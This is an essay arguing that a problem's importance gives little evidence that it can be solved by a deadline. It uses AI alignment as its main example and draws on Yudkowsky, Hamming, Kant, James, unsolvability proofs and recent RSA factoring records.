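# Why a problem's importance is weak evidence that it can be solved in time

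## What the inference from importance to solvability claims

The inference from importance concludes that a problem will be solved because it must be, as in "Alignment must be solved, so it will be." Both claims may be true, but the first is about how bad the world would be without a solution, and the second is about what researchers will find and when. People make the same inference about diseases and energy sources, though the argument over it is now sharpest in artificial intelligence (AI).

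AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by training it on examples, on people's ratings of its answers or on written principles. The model then has to extend what it learned to situations the training never covered, and it may do so wrongly. Singh (2026) explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that once a system is much more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to judge its reasoning or notice when it departs from their intentions.

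The claim that the problem must be solved, and by a deadline, goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Because it might become unstoppably powerful, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations and work out how to do so before they created it. That work is unfinished. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Singh reports.

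### Three senses of "solvable"

"Alignment can be solved" may mean any of three things.

- **Solvable in principle:** a solution exists and is compatible with logic and physical law.
- **Solvable eventually:** people could find the solution, given as much time and as many attempts as they need.
- **Solvable in time:** people, with the effort and methods they will actually have, would find the solution before the date after which it no longer helps.

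A problem that is solvable in time is solvable eventually, and one that is solvable eventually is solvable in principle. Neither implication holds in reverse. A proof may exist that no one would ever find, and a cure that researchers find in 2090 cannot help a patient in 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, accepts the two weaker claims and denies only the strongest. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) says that nothing in it is about impossibility in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, Yudkowsky writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary science would get there without the textbook if it had a century and unlimited retries. The essay denies that researchers are on course to succeed by the deadline, on a first attempt that they cannot repeat. It uses the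 history of neural networks to show that even a simple solution can take a long time to find. Most networks used to pass signals between layers with the sigmoid, a fiddly mathematical function. A far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, works much better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it.

Alignment researchers often assert confidently, in a single sentence, that the problem is "solvable in principle", sometimes with a loose analogy for support. A forum discussion of the phrase showed how weak this claim is. One contributor took it to mean that there is a possible world in which people have solved alignment. Another asked whether "possible" meant reachable from the present state of the world, but it meant only consistent with the laws of logic. The first contributor gave the example of a world in which people would have solved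 alignment if, and only if, nobody had assassinated Abraham Lincoln in 1865. In that case, nobody alive today will solve alignment, even though it remains solvable in principle.

If alignment is solvable in principle, that rules out only one way of failing, so it doesn't show that alignment will be solved in time. People can mistake the first claim for the second because the question of solvability seems decisive, since the whole field would be pointless if alignment were unsolvable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes the distinction in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

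The answer also depends on what counts as a solution. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asks for a general guarantee that a system will meet its target across open-ended conditions. He argues that nobody can have one, but allows that narrow, well-specified alignment problems may be solvable. Yudkowsky would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. The two could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether "alignment" is solvable in principle. Großmann also thinks alignment is not the kind of problem people solve once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took the same view in an October 2026 interview, reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. If they are right, "in time" has to mean something like "before each more capable system arrives", and a single success would not be enough.

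### Four versions of the inference

People who pass from "must" to "will" do not all have the same argument in mind. At least four are in circulation.

The simplest version of the inference goes directly from need to solvability: the world needs a solution, therefore there is one. Hardly anybody defends this when it is stated outright, but some published sentences have the same form. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" for the technical, social and legal means of keeping powerful technologies under control. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) concedes that containment does not look possible and then writes: "And yet for all our sakes, containment must be possible." Here "must" can express either a demand (containment had better be possible) or a conclusion (containment is surely possible), and "for all our sakes" supports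 only the demand. Suleyman does not rely on the conclusion, since he writes in the same essay that nobody has a plan and that an uncontained future looks increasingly likely.

In its simplest form, this inference is what logicians call an appeal to consequences, which concludes that a claim is true because something good would follow if it were. Consequences are a good reason for choosing what to do, but not for believing a claim. Faster-than-light travel would greatly help space exploration, but nobody expects it to be possible for that reason.

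**Duty.** Another version of the inference relies on the moral principle that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do ("ought implies can", usually traced to Immanuel Kant). If AI companies have a duty to solve alignment, it seems to follow that they can. But the same principle implies that if the companies cannot solve alignment in time, they have no duty to do so, only a duty to try, or a duty not to build the systems that would need it. Anyone who is unsure whether the companies can solve it in time should therefore be equally unsure whether they have a duty to, and cannot use the duty to settle the question.

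Altman's public statements in September 2026 show that someone can assert a duty to solve a problem while leaving open whether it can be solved. Altman wrote that every leading lab "must deliver on this" and that "there is no reason any of us should come to work if we cannot", as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. The words "if we cannot" allow for failure. The same month Altman told a conference "We will get it right", and said that if companies could not keep safety ahead of their systems' abilities they would "slow down or stop", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid' but 'should trust' AI firms*. A company that stopped would arguably have done its duty, but alignment would remain unsolved.

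**Effort.** One version of the inference is that important problems attract people, money and computing power, and that this effort brings solutions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued along these lines after Altman's talk, MyJoyOnline reports. He said labs have strong reasons to work on alignment because those that neglect it will fall behind and face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supports the claim that effort helps. In Transformer's article, he judges the risk to be "very elastic to how much people try".

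Either link can fail. Greenblatt also told the magazine that less effort had gone into methods for supervising smarter-than-human systems than he had hoped, even though the stakes were well known. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the same article, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but does not expect companies to achieve it without regulation, which implies that he doubts the stakes alone will motivate them enough. Zuckerberg's incentives may also direct effort toward a different problem. Liability rewards a company for preventing harms that a court could later hold it responsible for, and those may or may not be the harms that make alignment important.

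The last version appeals to humanity's track record: people have always solved the problems they had to solve. Suleyman sketches a form of it, in which people point to cars, planes and medicines as technologies that societies learned to regulate, and answers, "If only it were that simple." This type of argument is reasonable, because past success is often a fair guide to future success. But the record has to include failures, and somebody has to decide which problems people "had to" solve before looking at how each one turned out. Otherwise, any unsolved problem can be dismissed as one that people didn't really have to solve, since they managed to live without a solution. The record would then contain only successes, no matter how many problems people had failed to solve.

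The arguments from need alone and from duty provide no evidence that a solution is coming. Both apply equally to any sufficiently desirable goal, including impossible ones, so they cannot distinguish possible goals from impossible ones. The arguments from effort and from the track record, however, make claims about how the world works. If those claims are true, importance is some evidence that a solution is coming.

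### What it takes for importance to be evidence

A fact is evidence for an outcome when the outcome is more frequent where the fact holds than where it does not. To apply this to importance, imagine a large collection of open problems, each with a date by which a solution would be needed. Sort them into important and unimportant, wait until the dates have passed, and compare the share that people solved in time in each group. If *S* stands for "solved in time" and *I* for "important", importance is evidence of success when

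P(*S* | *I*) > P(*S* | not *I*),

where P(*S* | *I*) is the probability of success given that the problem is important. The evidence is weak when the two rates are close and strong when they are far apart.

As an invented example, suppose that people solve 33 out of every 100 important problems in time and 30 out of every 100 unimportant ones, and that the two groups are equally large. A forecaster who knows nothing about a problem should give it a 31.5 per cent chance of being solved in time. After learning that the problem is important, the forecaster should raise that to 33 per cent, a change too small to matter for most purposes. If the rates were 80 and 10 instead, the same information would raise the forecast from 45 per cent to 80 per cent. The real rates depend on effort, difficulty and deadlines, and estimating them takes a model and some data.

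The two groups compared should differ in their stakes but be alike in what is already known about them, such as how long the problems have been open and whether any method has made progress. A forecaster can then see whether importance adds anything to that knowledge. Without this matching, importance could look like a bad sign, because many unimportant problems are also small, and most of those are solved quickly.

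Importance is weak evidence that a problem will be solved in time if people solve important problems only slightly more often than comparable unimportant ones. Both rates could still be high or low. If people solved 91 per cent of important problems in time and 90 per cent of comparable unimportant ones, the right forecast for an important problem would still be 91 per cent. Importance would count against success only if people solved important problems less often than comparable unimportant ones. Someone who rejects the inference from importance can therefore consistently be optimistic about alignment, as long as the optimism has another source.

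One such optimist is David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, Transformer reports. The stakes had not changed, but he had come to think that existing models were better aligned than he had expected. That kind of fact can change a forecast a lot. Whether it justified such a large change in this case is a separate question, which depends on the models and not on how badly a solution is needed.

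### Hamming's definition of importance

In one sense of "important", the inference from importance to solvability holds. In 1986 the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, gave a talk on why so few scientists do significant work. He said a large part of the reason was that most of them do not work on important problems. He used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then whether they were working on them.

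*You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) then discusses what "important" means. Hamming observed that nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money the researcher wanted. He said these "are not important problems because we do not have an attack", meaning a promising way to start. Hamming therefore judges a problem's importance by whether researchers have an attack, rather than by the size of its consequences.

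This is sensible as advice on choosing a research topic, because a scientist has one career and should spend it on problems that combine high stakes with a way forward. It doesn't help a forecaster. If "important" already means that there is a reasonable attack, then important problems do have better prospects than others, but only by definition. A forecaster would have to find out whether there is a reasonable attack on alignment before calling it important in Hamming's sense, and the label would then add no information about its prospects.

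The main danger is switching between the two senses of "important". Someone might show that alignment is important by pointing to what is at stake, then treat it as important in the sense that implies there is a way to attack it. This mistake is easy to make, and Hamming comes close to it. A little later in the talk, he says that most great scientists have ten to twenty important problems "for which they are looking for an attack". By the stricter definition, a problem that still lacks an attack would not count as important.

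From here on, a problem's importance means how much better the world would be if the problem were solved, regardless of how hard it is to solve. Time travel may be enormously important in this sense, but that is no reason to expect anyone to achieve it.

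## Why technical difficulty does not depend on who needs the answer

Needing something does not make it possible. This is obvious with time travel but easier to forget when the problem is a disease, a code or an AI system. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Beyond the Reach of God* tries to make the point vivid with a thought experiment that he says he invented to break his own optimism. He had noticed that he was assuming, without argument, that everything would be all right in the end.

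The thought experiment uses Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world made of square cells that are either alive or dead. A cell with exactly three living neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. These simple rules can carry out any computation a computer can, so a large enough grid could in principle contain thinking beings.

If someone ran such a grid on a computer and the beings in it suffered horribly, a benevolent God could intervene by altering the computer's transistors. But Yudkowsky argues that God could not change the mathematical fact of which grids follow from a given starting grid and set of rules, unless God can do what is logically impossible. The rules determine each grid from the previous one by counting each cell's live neighbours. They contain no term for innocence or agony, so the victims are saved only if the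 right cells happen to be alive.

As far as physicists know, the laws of nature are like the rules of the grid in that they relate quantities such as mass, charge and distance, and have no term for anyone's welfare. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that we live in a world "where challenges are not calibrated to your skills". A teacher calibrates an exam by choosing questions that the students have a fair chance of answering, but nobody chose the dangers of the twelfth century to suit a peasant's abilities. The peasant could do nothing to escape death, and understanding the situation perfectly would not have helped.

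Someone who believes in a God who intervenes can reject this last step, and the essay doesn't argue against that belief. It is aimed at people who don't hold that belief but still reason as if some outcomes were not allowed.

The argument proves that nothing guarantees a solution, but not that failure is likely. Physical laws don't depend on whether an outcome helps or harms people, so an important problem can turn out to be easy. Scurvy killed sailors for centuries, and the cure was fresh fruit. The probability of failure has to be estimated from other evidence. Yudkowsky himself presents the exercise as a preliminary, saying that people who cannot picture a lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens are not yet ready to argue about probabilities.

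Neutrality is also compatible with people helping each other. People are part of the physical world and care what happens, so a need can change events by moving someone to act. But the facts they find when they act, such as which molecules kill a bacterium or how long the shortest proof of a theorem is, are the same whoever is asking.

### Should we expect a barely friendly world?

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the world is worse than neutral for observers like us. It combines the anthropic principle, that observers can only exist where conditions permit them, with the Copernican principle, that we should expect to be typical observers. According to the post, far more possible worlds barely permit observers than suit them well. A typical observer should therefore expect a world just friendly enough to have produced observers, and should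 expect anything outside those familiar conditions, including new technology, to be lethal by default.

The support for "far more" is geometric. We can treat each physical constant as a dimension and assume, for simplicity, that the combinations that permit life fill a ball. The outer tenth of the ball's radius then contains 1 − 0.9^*d* of its volume, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is 27 per cent in three dimensions, 88 per cent in twenty and over 99 per cent in fifty. So a random point in a region with many dimensions almost certainly lies near the edge.

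The geometry is right, but a universe can be near the edge without being in danger, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Perhaps stars could not exist if the strong nuclear force were slightly weaker. That would put our universe near the edge, but it would threaten nobody, since the force is not weakening. The commenter also thought that a high-technology civilisation could survive in more kinds of universe than early humans could have evolved in, so leaving our original conditions need not make things worse. Another gap in the argument is that friendly worlds may be rare and still contain most observers, if each has many more observers than a harsh one. A typical observer would then live in a friendly world.

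Much of the post is about a different obstacle. The author imagines a monster that will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity. People know about it and could defeat it at a realistic cost, but the author expects them to fail because leaders who spend money on defeating the monster lose ground to leaders who spend it on growth or weapons. This may be too pessimistic, and the commenter offers the worldwide agreement to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a counterexample. Either way, the claim is about whether people will make the effort, since the monster is technically beatable.

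The author says the full model "can easily be wrong" and told the commenter that most of the objections could easily be correct. The safer starting assumption is neutrality, which gives no reason to expect a particular technical problem to be easy or hard.

### Two things that no demand can produce

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that what people are looking for does not exist. One example is a formula for the quintic equation. School pupils learn a formula that solves any quadratic equation, *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, from its coefficients *a*, *b* and *c*, using arithmetic and a square root. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century found longer formulas for equations that go up to *x*³ and *x*⁴. The quintic goes up to *x*⁵, and mathematicians looked for a similar formula for more than 250 years. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from the coefficients with arithmetic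 and roots (square roots, cube roots and so on) solves every quintic.

Vladimir Arnold later gave the version of the proof that is easiest to picture. If the coefficients of a quintic move gradually through the complex numbers and return to where they began, the equation has the same five solutions as before, but some of them may have swapped places. The right path can rearrange the solutions in any order, and the values given by a correct formula would have to change places in the same way.

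A formula with only arithmetic in it cannot track solutions that swap places, since its value returns to where it started whenever the coefficients do. Root signs help, because a square root that starts as 2 can come back as −2. But if the coefficients make one round trip, A, then another, B, then A backwards, then B backwards, the backward trips cancel whatever A and B did to the root, so a formula with one layer of roots ends up where it began. Combining these longer trips in the same way cancels the effect on roots inside roots, one layer at a time. When an equation has only two, three or four solutions, the combined trips soon stop swapping them, so this argument does not rule out a formula. With five solutions, however many layers of roots a formula has, some combined trip swaps the solutions but leaves the formula's value unchanged.

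The other example is a general test that could tell, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Software companies would pay a great deal for such a test, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. If someone had written such a test, called H, it would be easy to write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish with its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "finishes", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, either answer from H about D is wrong, so H is not a correct test.

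Neither proof depends on how badly anyone wants the formula or the test. A bigger prize would only have paid more people to look for something that does not exist. Some researchers have used Turing's question, now called the halting problem, to argue that alignment is impossible. But for most open problems, no one has proved whether a solution exists.

### Problems with too many steps

For other problems, people have a method that is certain to work but that nobody could ever finish. For example, if a number is the product of two unknown primes, a one-page program can find them by dividing the number by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each further prime until a division leaves no remainder. The problem is therefore solvable in principle, but if the number has 2,048 binary digits (bits), the program could need more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

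Cleverer methods need fewer steps. The standard one for large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which factors a number *N* in roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps. This grows far more slowly than the number of trial divisions, but still steeply. Someone may find a better method tomorrow. If so, they will have discovered something that was already true of numbers, and nobody can tell in advance whether there is anything of the kind to discover.

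A method can also be a great advance in theory and useless in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm that would let quantum computers solve some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. It is much faster than earlier methods for enormous keys but dramatically slower for keys of the size people use, according to the company's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). *Anthropic действительно совершили прорыв в криптографии, но это не взлом RSA* (2026) reports that an independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that a practical attack would need computing power on a galactic scale.

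### Codes, where people need opposite things

Cryptography is a good test of whether need affects difficulty, because some people need a problem to be easy and others need the same problem to be hard. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA encryption system in 1977. Each user publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. A computer can multiply two primes in an instant, but RSA is secure only if factoring the product to recover the primes is very hard. Thieves and spies would gain enormously if factoring were easy, while banks and their customers need it to be hard, so need cannot determine how difficult it is.

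The rewards for factoring have been large for decades. In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers with cash prizes for factoring them (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, 2026), and an attacker who could factor real keys would have earned far more than the prizes. In 1977 Martin Gardner had printed a 129-digit RSA number in Scientific American, with a forecast that breaking it would take millions of years. The blogger epistemologist factored it in about two and a half hours on a 16-core machine (*A Factorization From "The Art of Computer Programming"*, 2025). The forecasters badly overestimated the difficulty because they assumed the methods and machines of 1977, and the need for an answer did not make the number itself any easier to factor.

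Progress on larger numbers has been slower. In 2020 a French and American team set a record with a number of 829 bits, which took 2,700 years of processor time spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The record stood for six years and then fell twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a number of 862 bits on 3 September. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about 4,900 days of work for one graphics processor (GPU), or roughly $414,000. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits with the company's model Claude, as Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced. That took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

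AI agents helped with both records, chiefly by adapting existing software to run on GPUs. Lu reckoned that this had made the main stage of the calculation about ten times cheaper. But the method was still the number field sieve, whose running time climbs steeply as numbers get longer. RSA keys in current use normally have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, extrapolates from the sieve's running-time formula that factoring a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder than factoring Weis's number. At the speed of Weis's software, that would take about a trillion GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need a million years. A better method would overturn this estimate, and researchers are still looking for one. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), Google published new factoring results on 25 November, but they do not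 break RSA.

Neither the people who need codes to be secure nor the people who want to break them can change how hard the underlying mathematics is. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers trust a code mainly because skilled people have tried to break it and failed, but a later attempt may succeed. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the codes or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", including during the years when banks, hospitals and governments relied on the affected codes. The need for security did give people a reason to look for weaknesses and to start replacing the codes.

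The replacement codes have to be secure, however urgently people need them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack put no system in use at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the discovery had come at an ideal moment, while the world was still choosing its new codes, "unless AIs succeed in undermining all of our hard problems altogether".

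Green's exception is a mathematical possibility. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly over an open line, as a browser does with an online shop it has never contacted. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used the name Minicrypt for a hypothetical world in which this is impossible, but people who already share a secret key can still communicate securely. Nobody has proved that we do not live in Minicrypt. If we do, no secure public-key code exists, however much online shops need one.

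### Deutsch's reply

The physicist David Deutsch holds about the most optimistic view compatible with all this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Suppose the laws permitted some physical change, but nobody could bring it about no matter how much they knew. There would have to be an explanation for why every possible attempt failed. A regularity that strict would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the change after all.

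Deutsch may be wrong to infer that people can do whatever no law of nature forbids. A project might break no law and still need more matter or energy than any civilisation could collect, because of where things happen to be in the universe. Even if Deutsch is right, we cannot tell from his thesis when a problem will be solved, because "given the right knowledge" covers all the work that researchers have yet to do. The laws of nature allowed streptomycin to cure plague in 1348 as much as they do today, but nobody isolated the drug until 1943, centuries after the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more. Deutsch also holds that we cannot foresee the content of knowledge that no one has yet created, and it is hard to predict when a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be.

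Factoring is another case. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers in a manageable number of steps. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key. The largest number the site lists as factored by Shor's method on real hardware is 21.

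Deutsch's thesis would imply that a problem solvable in principle can eventually be solved, provided that people survive and keep looking. That makes it least useful for the problems with the highest stakes, where missing the deadline could end the search.

### When people can change the problem

People can often meet a need without solving the original problem. Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every quintic equation, but simple numerical methods give the solutions to as many decimal places as an engineer needs, perhaps ten. Programmers can't have a general test for whether a program will halt, as Turing proved, but they can write in a restricted style in which every loop must end, or set a timer that stops any program that runs too long.

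The more people need a result, the more reason they have to look for an easier problem whose solution would do just as well, though their need does not make the original problem any easier. A forecast should therefore specify whether it is about the stated problem or the need behind it, because the chance of meeting the need is at least as high, and sometimes much higher.

Attackers change the problem too. Cryptographers used to measure the strength of an RSA signature by the difficulty of factoring the key, but a forger needs only a valid signature. In autumn 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed how to forge signatures without factoring the key. The forger needs temporary access to a device that applies the secret key to whatever numbers it receives. After enough queries and a long calculation, the forger can sign anything without the device. For a 1,024-bit key, the team's calculation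 took the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one processor core, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 years for factoring the key, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (2026) explains that this attack works only on "textbook" RSA, which website certificates do not use. Ordinary signatures include padding, fixed data that the signer adds to make forgery harder. But *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that by November AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved that padding gives no extra protection when the attacker controls at least about half of the block that the victim signs.

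A partial solution or a substitute is not always good enough. A partial solution is useful when it brings part of the benefit, as with a drug that cures 60 per cent of patients. It is worth much less when a single failure defeats the purpose, as with a dyke that is sound along only 99 per cent of its length. A substitute has to do the same job without running into the same obstacle. The new encryption standards seem to meet both conditions, since they rest on different mathematics from the codes in which OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses. People also need time to adopt a substitute. The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

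Avoiding a problem works only for those who control whether it arises. A company can decide not to build a dangerous technology, but it is still exposed to the danger if its rivals build it.

For some needs, none of these options is left. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that attackers are collecting encrypted messages now to decrypt once they are able to. A new code will protect messages sent after people adopt it, but those already collected are still in the old code and will stay secret only as long as that code is too hard to break.

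## Why the need for a solution is mistaken for evidence of one

Needing an answer does not make it easier to find. Few people would dispute this about factoring large numbers or time travel, yet many expect researchers to solve an important problem because it is important. Some of them have an argument, and philosophers have developed several that go from what we ought to do, or need to do, to what we may believe. These arguments have some force in the cases they were meant for. Other people have no argument, and perhaps wanting a solution makes it seem more likely to them. Psychologists have been testing whether desire has this effect since the 1950s, and their results are more mixed than the popular notion of wishful thinking suggests.

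### From "ought" to "can"

People who argue from duty rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". This reasoning seems right in a case from Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where a prince threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could, and that he knows this because he knows he ought to. He can refuse simply by choosing to, without having to discover anything or get lucky. A medical researcher can choose to look for a cure, but choosing isn't enough to find one.

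If a duty to succeed implies the ability to succeed, then inability equally implies that there is no such duty. In terms of probability, if a duty *D* implies an ability *A*, then P(*A*) ≥ P(*D*). Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the duty but only 30 per cent sure of the ability is therefore inconsistent. They could raise the second number to at least 95 per cent or lower the first to at most 30 per cent, and logic alone does not determine which they should do.

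High stakes support only a conditional duty to solve a problem if we can. If we add the principle that "ought" implies "can", it follows that we have the duty exactly when we have the ability, which leaves open whether we have either. We would need to know that we can solve the problem before we could say that we ought to, so we can't use the duty as evidence of the ability.

Some philosophers reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". In a 1984 paper, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined that Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock, then goes to a film at five, knowing that he will then be unable to arrive on time. It would be odd if Adams could get out of the obligation by making it impossible to keep. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, people can have duties they are unable to perform, so the existence of a duty doesn't show that anyone can fulfil it.

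The "must" in "this must be solved" often means that something bad will happen otherwise, not that anyone has a duty to solve it. A doctor who says that a patient must have a new liver within a week means that the patient will die without one. That can be true even when there is no donor and nobody has done anything wrong. To conclude that the patient will get a liver, we would also need to know that the patient will survive, which is in doubt. Because the two senses are easy to confuse, a listener who hears that we must solve a problem to avoid suffering may apply the principle that people can do whatever they have a duty to do. That principle applies only to duties.

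### Kant's argument for believing in what duty requires

Kant also argued, more ambitiously, that a duty can entitle us to a belief about how the world is. He held that we have a duty to promote the highest good, a world in which people are perfectly virtuous and are happy in proportion to their virtue. It makes no sense to pursue an end we think is impossible. But nature does not make good people happy, and nobody becomes perfectly virtuous in one lifetime. Kant thought the highest good was possible only if there is a God to match happiness to virtue and an immortal soul with endless time to improve. He concluded that we are entitled to believe in both, although we cannot know that either exists. He called such beliefs postulates of practical reason.

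Thomas Wizenmann, a young critic, objected in 1787 that we cannot infer that a thing exists from our need for it. He compared Kant to a man in love who dreams up an ideally beautiful person and concludes that such a person must exist somewhere. In a footnote to the *Critique*, Kant agreed with Wizenmann about every need that comes from inclination, meaning what we happen to want. But he thought the need for the highest good was different, because it comes from a moral law that binds every rational being.

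Even if we accept Kant's answer, it does little to justify expecting a cure or a technical breakthrough. Most of our reasons for wanting those are what Kant called inclinations. Where we do have a duty, it is to promote the end, which requires only that the end be possible. Kant also reserved the argument for questions that evidence and theory could never settle, whereas researchers can gather evidence about whether a drug works or a method scales.

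A common objection is that the argument justifies hope or commitment, but not belief. We can hope for an outcome and work for it whether its chance is 2 per cent or 90, as long as we do not think it impossible, but a forecaster has to estimate that chance. Someone who devotes a career to an unlikely cure may be reasonable, but a patient cannot infer from their devotion when the cure will arrive.

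### James's climber

William James gave the best-known defence of believing ahead of the evidence. In an essay reprinted in *The Will to Believe* (1897), he imagines himself trapped in the Alps, with no escape except a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, his feet will be steady and he may well land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concludes that he would be wise to believe what he wishes, because the belief helps make itself true.

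Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose a climber who is sure of failing has a 30 per cent chance of landing safely, a climber who is sure of succeeding has an 80 per cent chance, and the chance rises evenly in between. With confidence *c* on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of success is

*f*(*c*) = 0.3 + 0.5*c*.

The climber's belief is accurate when *f*(*c*) = *c*, which happens at 60 per cent. Being certain raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, but leaves the climber overconfident by 20 points. So even here the most useful belief is inaccurate. A friend watching, whose opinion doesn't affect the jump, should expect a climber who is certain to succeed to fall one time in five.

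James's argument works only if confidence raises the chance of success. A mathematician's confidence has no effect on whether a conjecture is true or a proof exists. James agreed, writing that in our dealings with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". Confidence may still affect whether the mathematician finds the proof by a given date, since a confident person may keep working longer. Believing that a problem can be solved in time can therefore help make that true, but only if the problem is solvable in principle.

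Confidence can also lower the chance of success. If people are sure someone will solve a problem, they have less reason to work on it, fund it or prepare for failure. The psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer found similarly mixed effects in a 2002 study of graduates looking for jobs. Those who expected to succeed did better, but those who spent more time fantasizing about success sent out fewer applications and got fewer offers.

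It also matters that James's climber has no alternative. Suppose a rescue party would reach the ledge nine times out of ten. The climber should then wait, because even the most confident jump succeeds only eight times out of ten. A climber who had convinced himself that the jump would work would probably choose the worse option. There are often alternatives to solving a research problem, such as looking for a substitute or postponing whatever creates the deadline, and people who are certain of a solution have little reason to consider them.

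### Acting as if a problem is solvable

We can get most of what James wanted without believing anything beyond the evidence. The crew of a sinking ship should keep sending distress calls even if they think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the radio works, because the calls take little effort and might save their lives. In sending them, the crew act as if the radio works, but they should also launch the lifeboats, which would be unnecessary if they believed that help was coming.

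Researchers choosing among methods can assume that the problem has a solution, because if it has none, every method fails and their choice makes no difference. Other decisions depend on how likely a solution is. A government deciding whether to prepare a substitute, or a company deciding whether to delay a product until someone has made it safe, will choose differently if the chance is 10 per cent than if it is 90. If they assume success, they will be unprepared if no solution arrives.

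The distinction between working on a problem and expecting to solve it is hard to maintain in public, because people infer beliefs from behaviour. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports two experiments with laboratory financial markets. Some participants bet more heavily on the outcomes they wanted, which led others to overestimate how favourable the bettors' information was. Trading therefore made wishful thinking worse instead of correcting it. Similarly, when a company spends heavily on an important problem, outsiders may conclude that its staff expect to succeed, although the spending might be worthwhile even with a 5 per cent chance of success.

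### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

People tend to expect what they want. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But some voters may have backed a candidate because they expected him to win, and others may have heard mostly good things about one candidate, which would affect both their vote and their forecast. *Desirability bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. To show it, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing the information they have.

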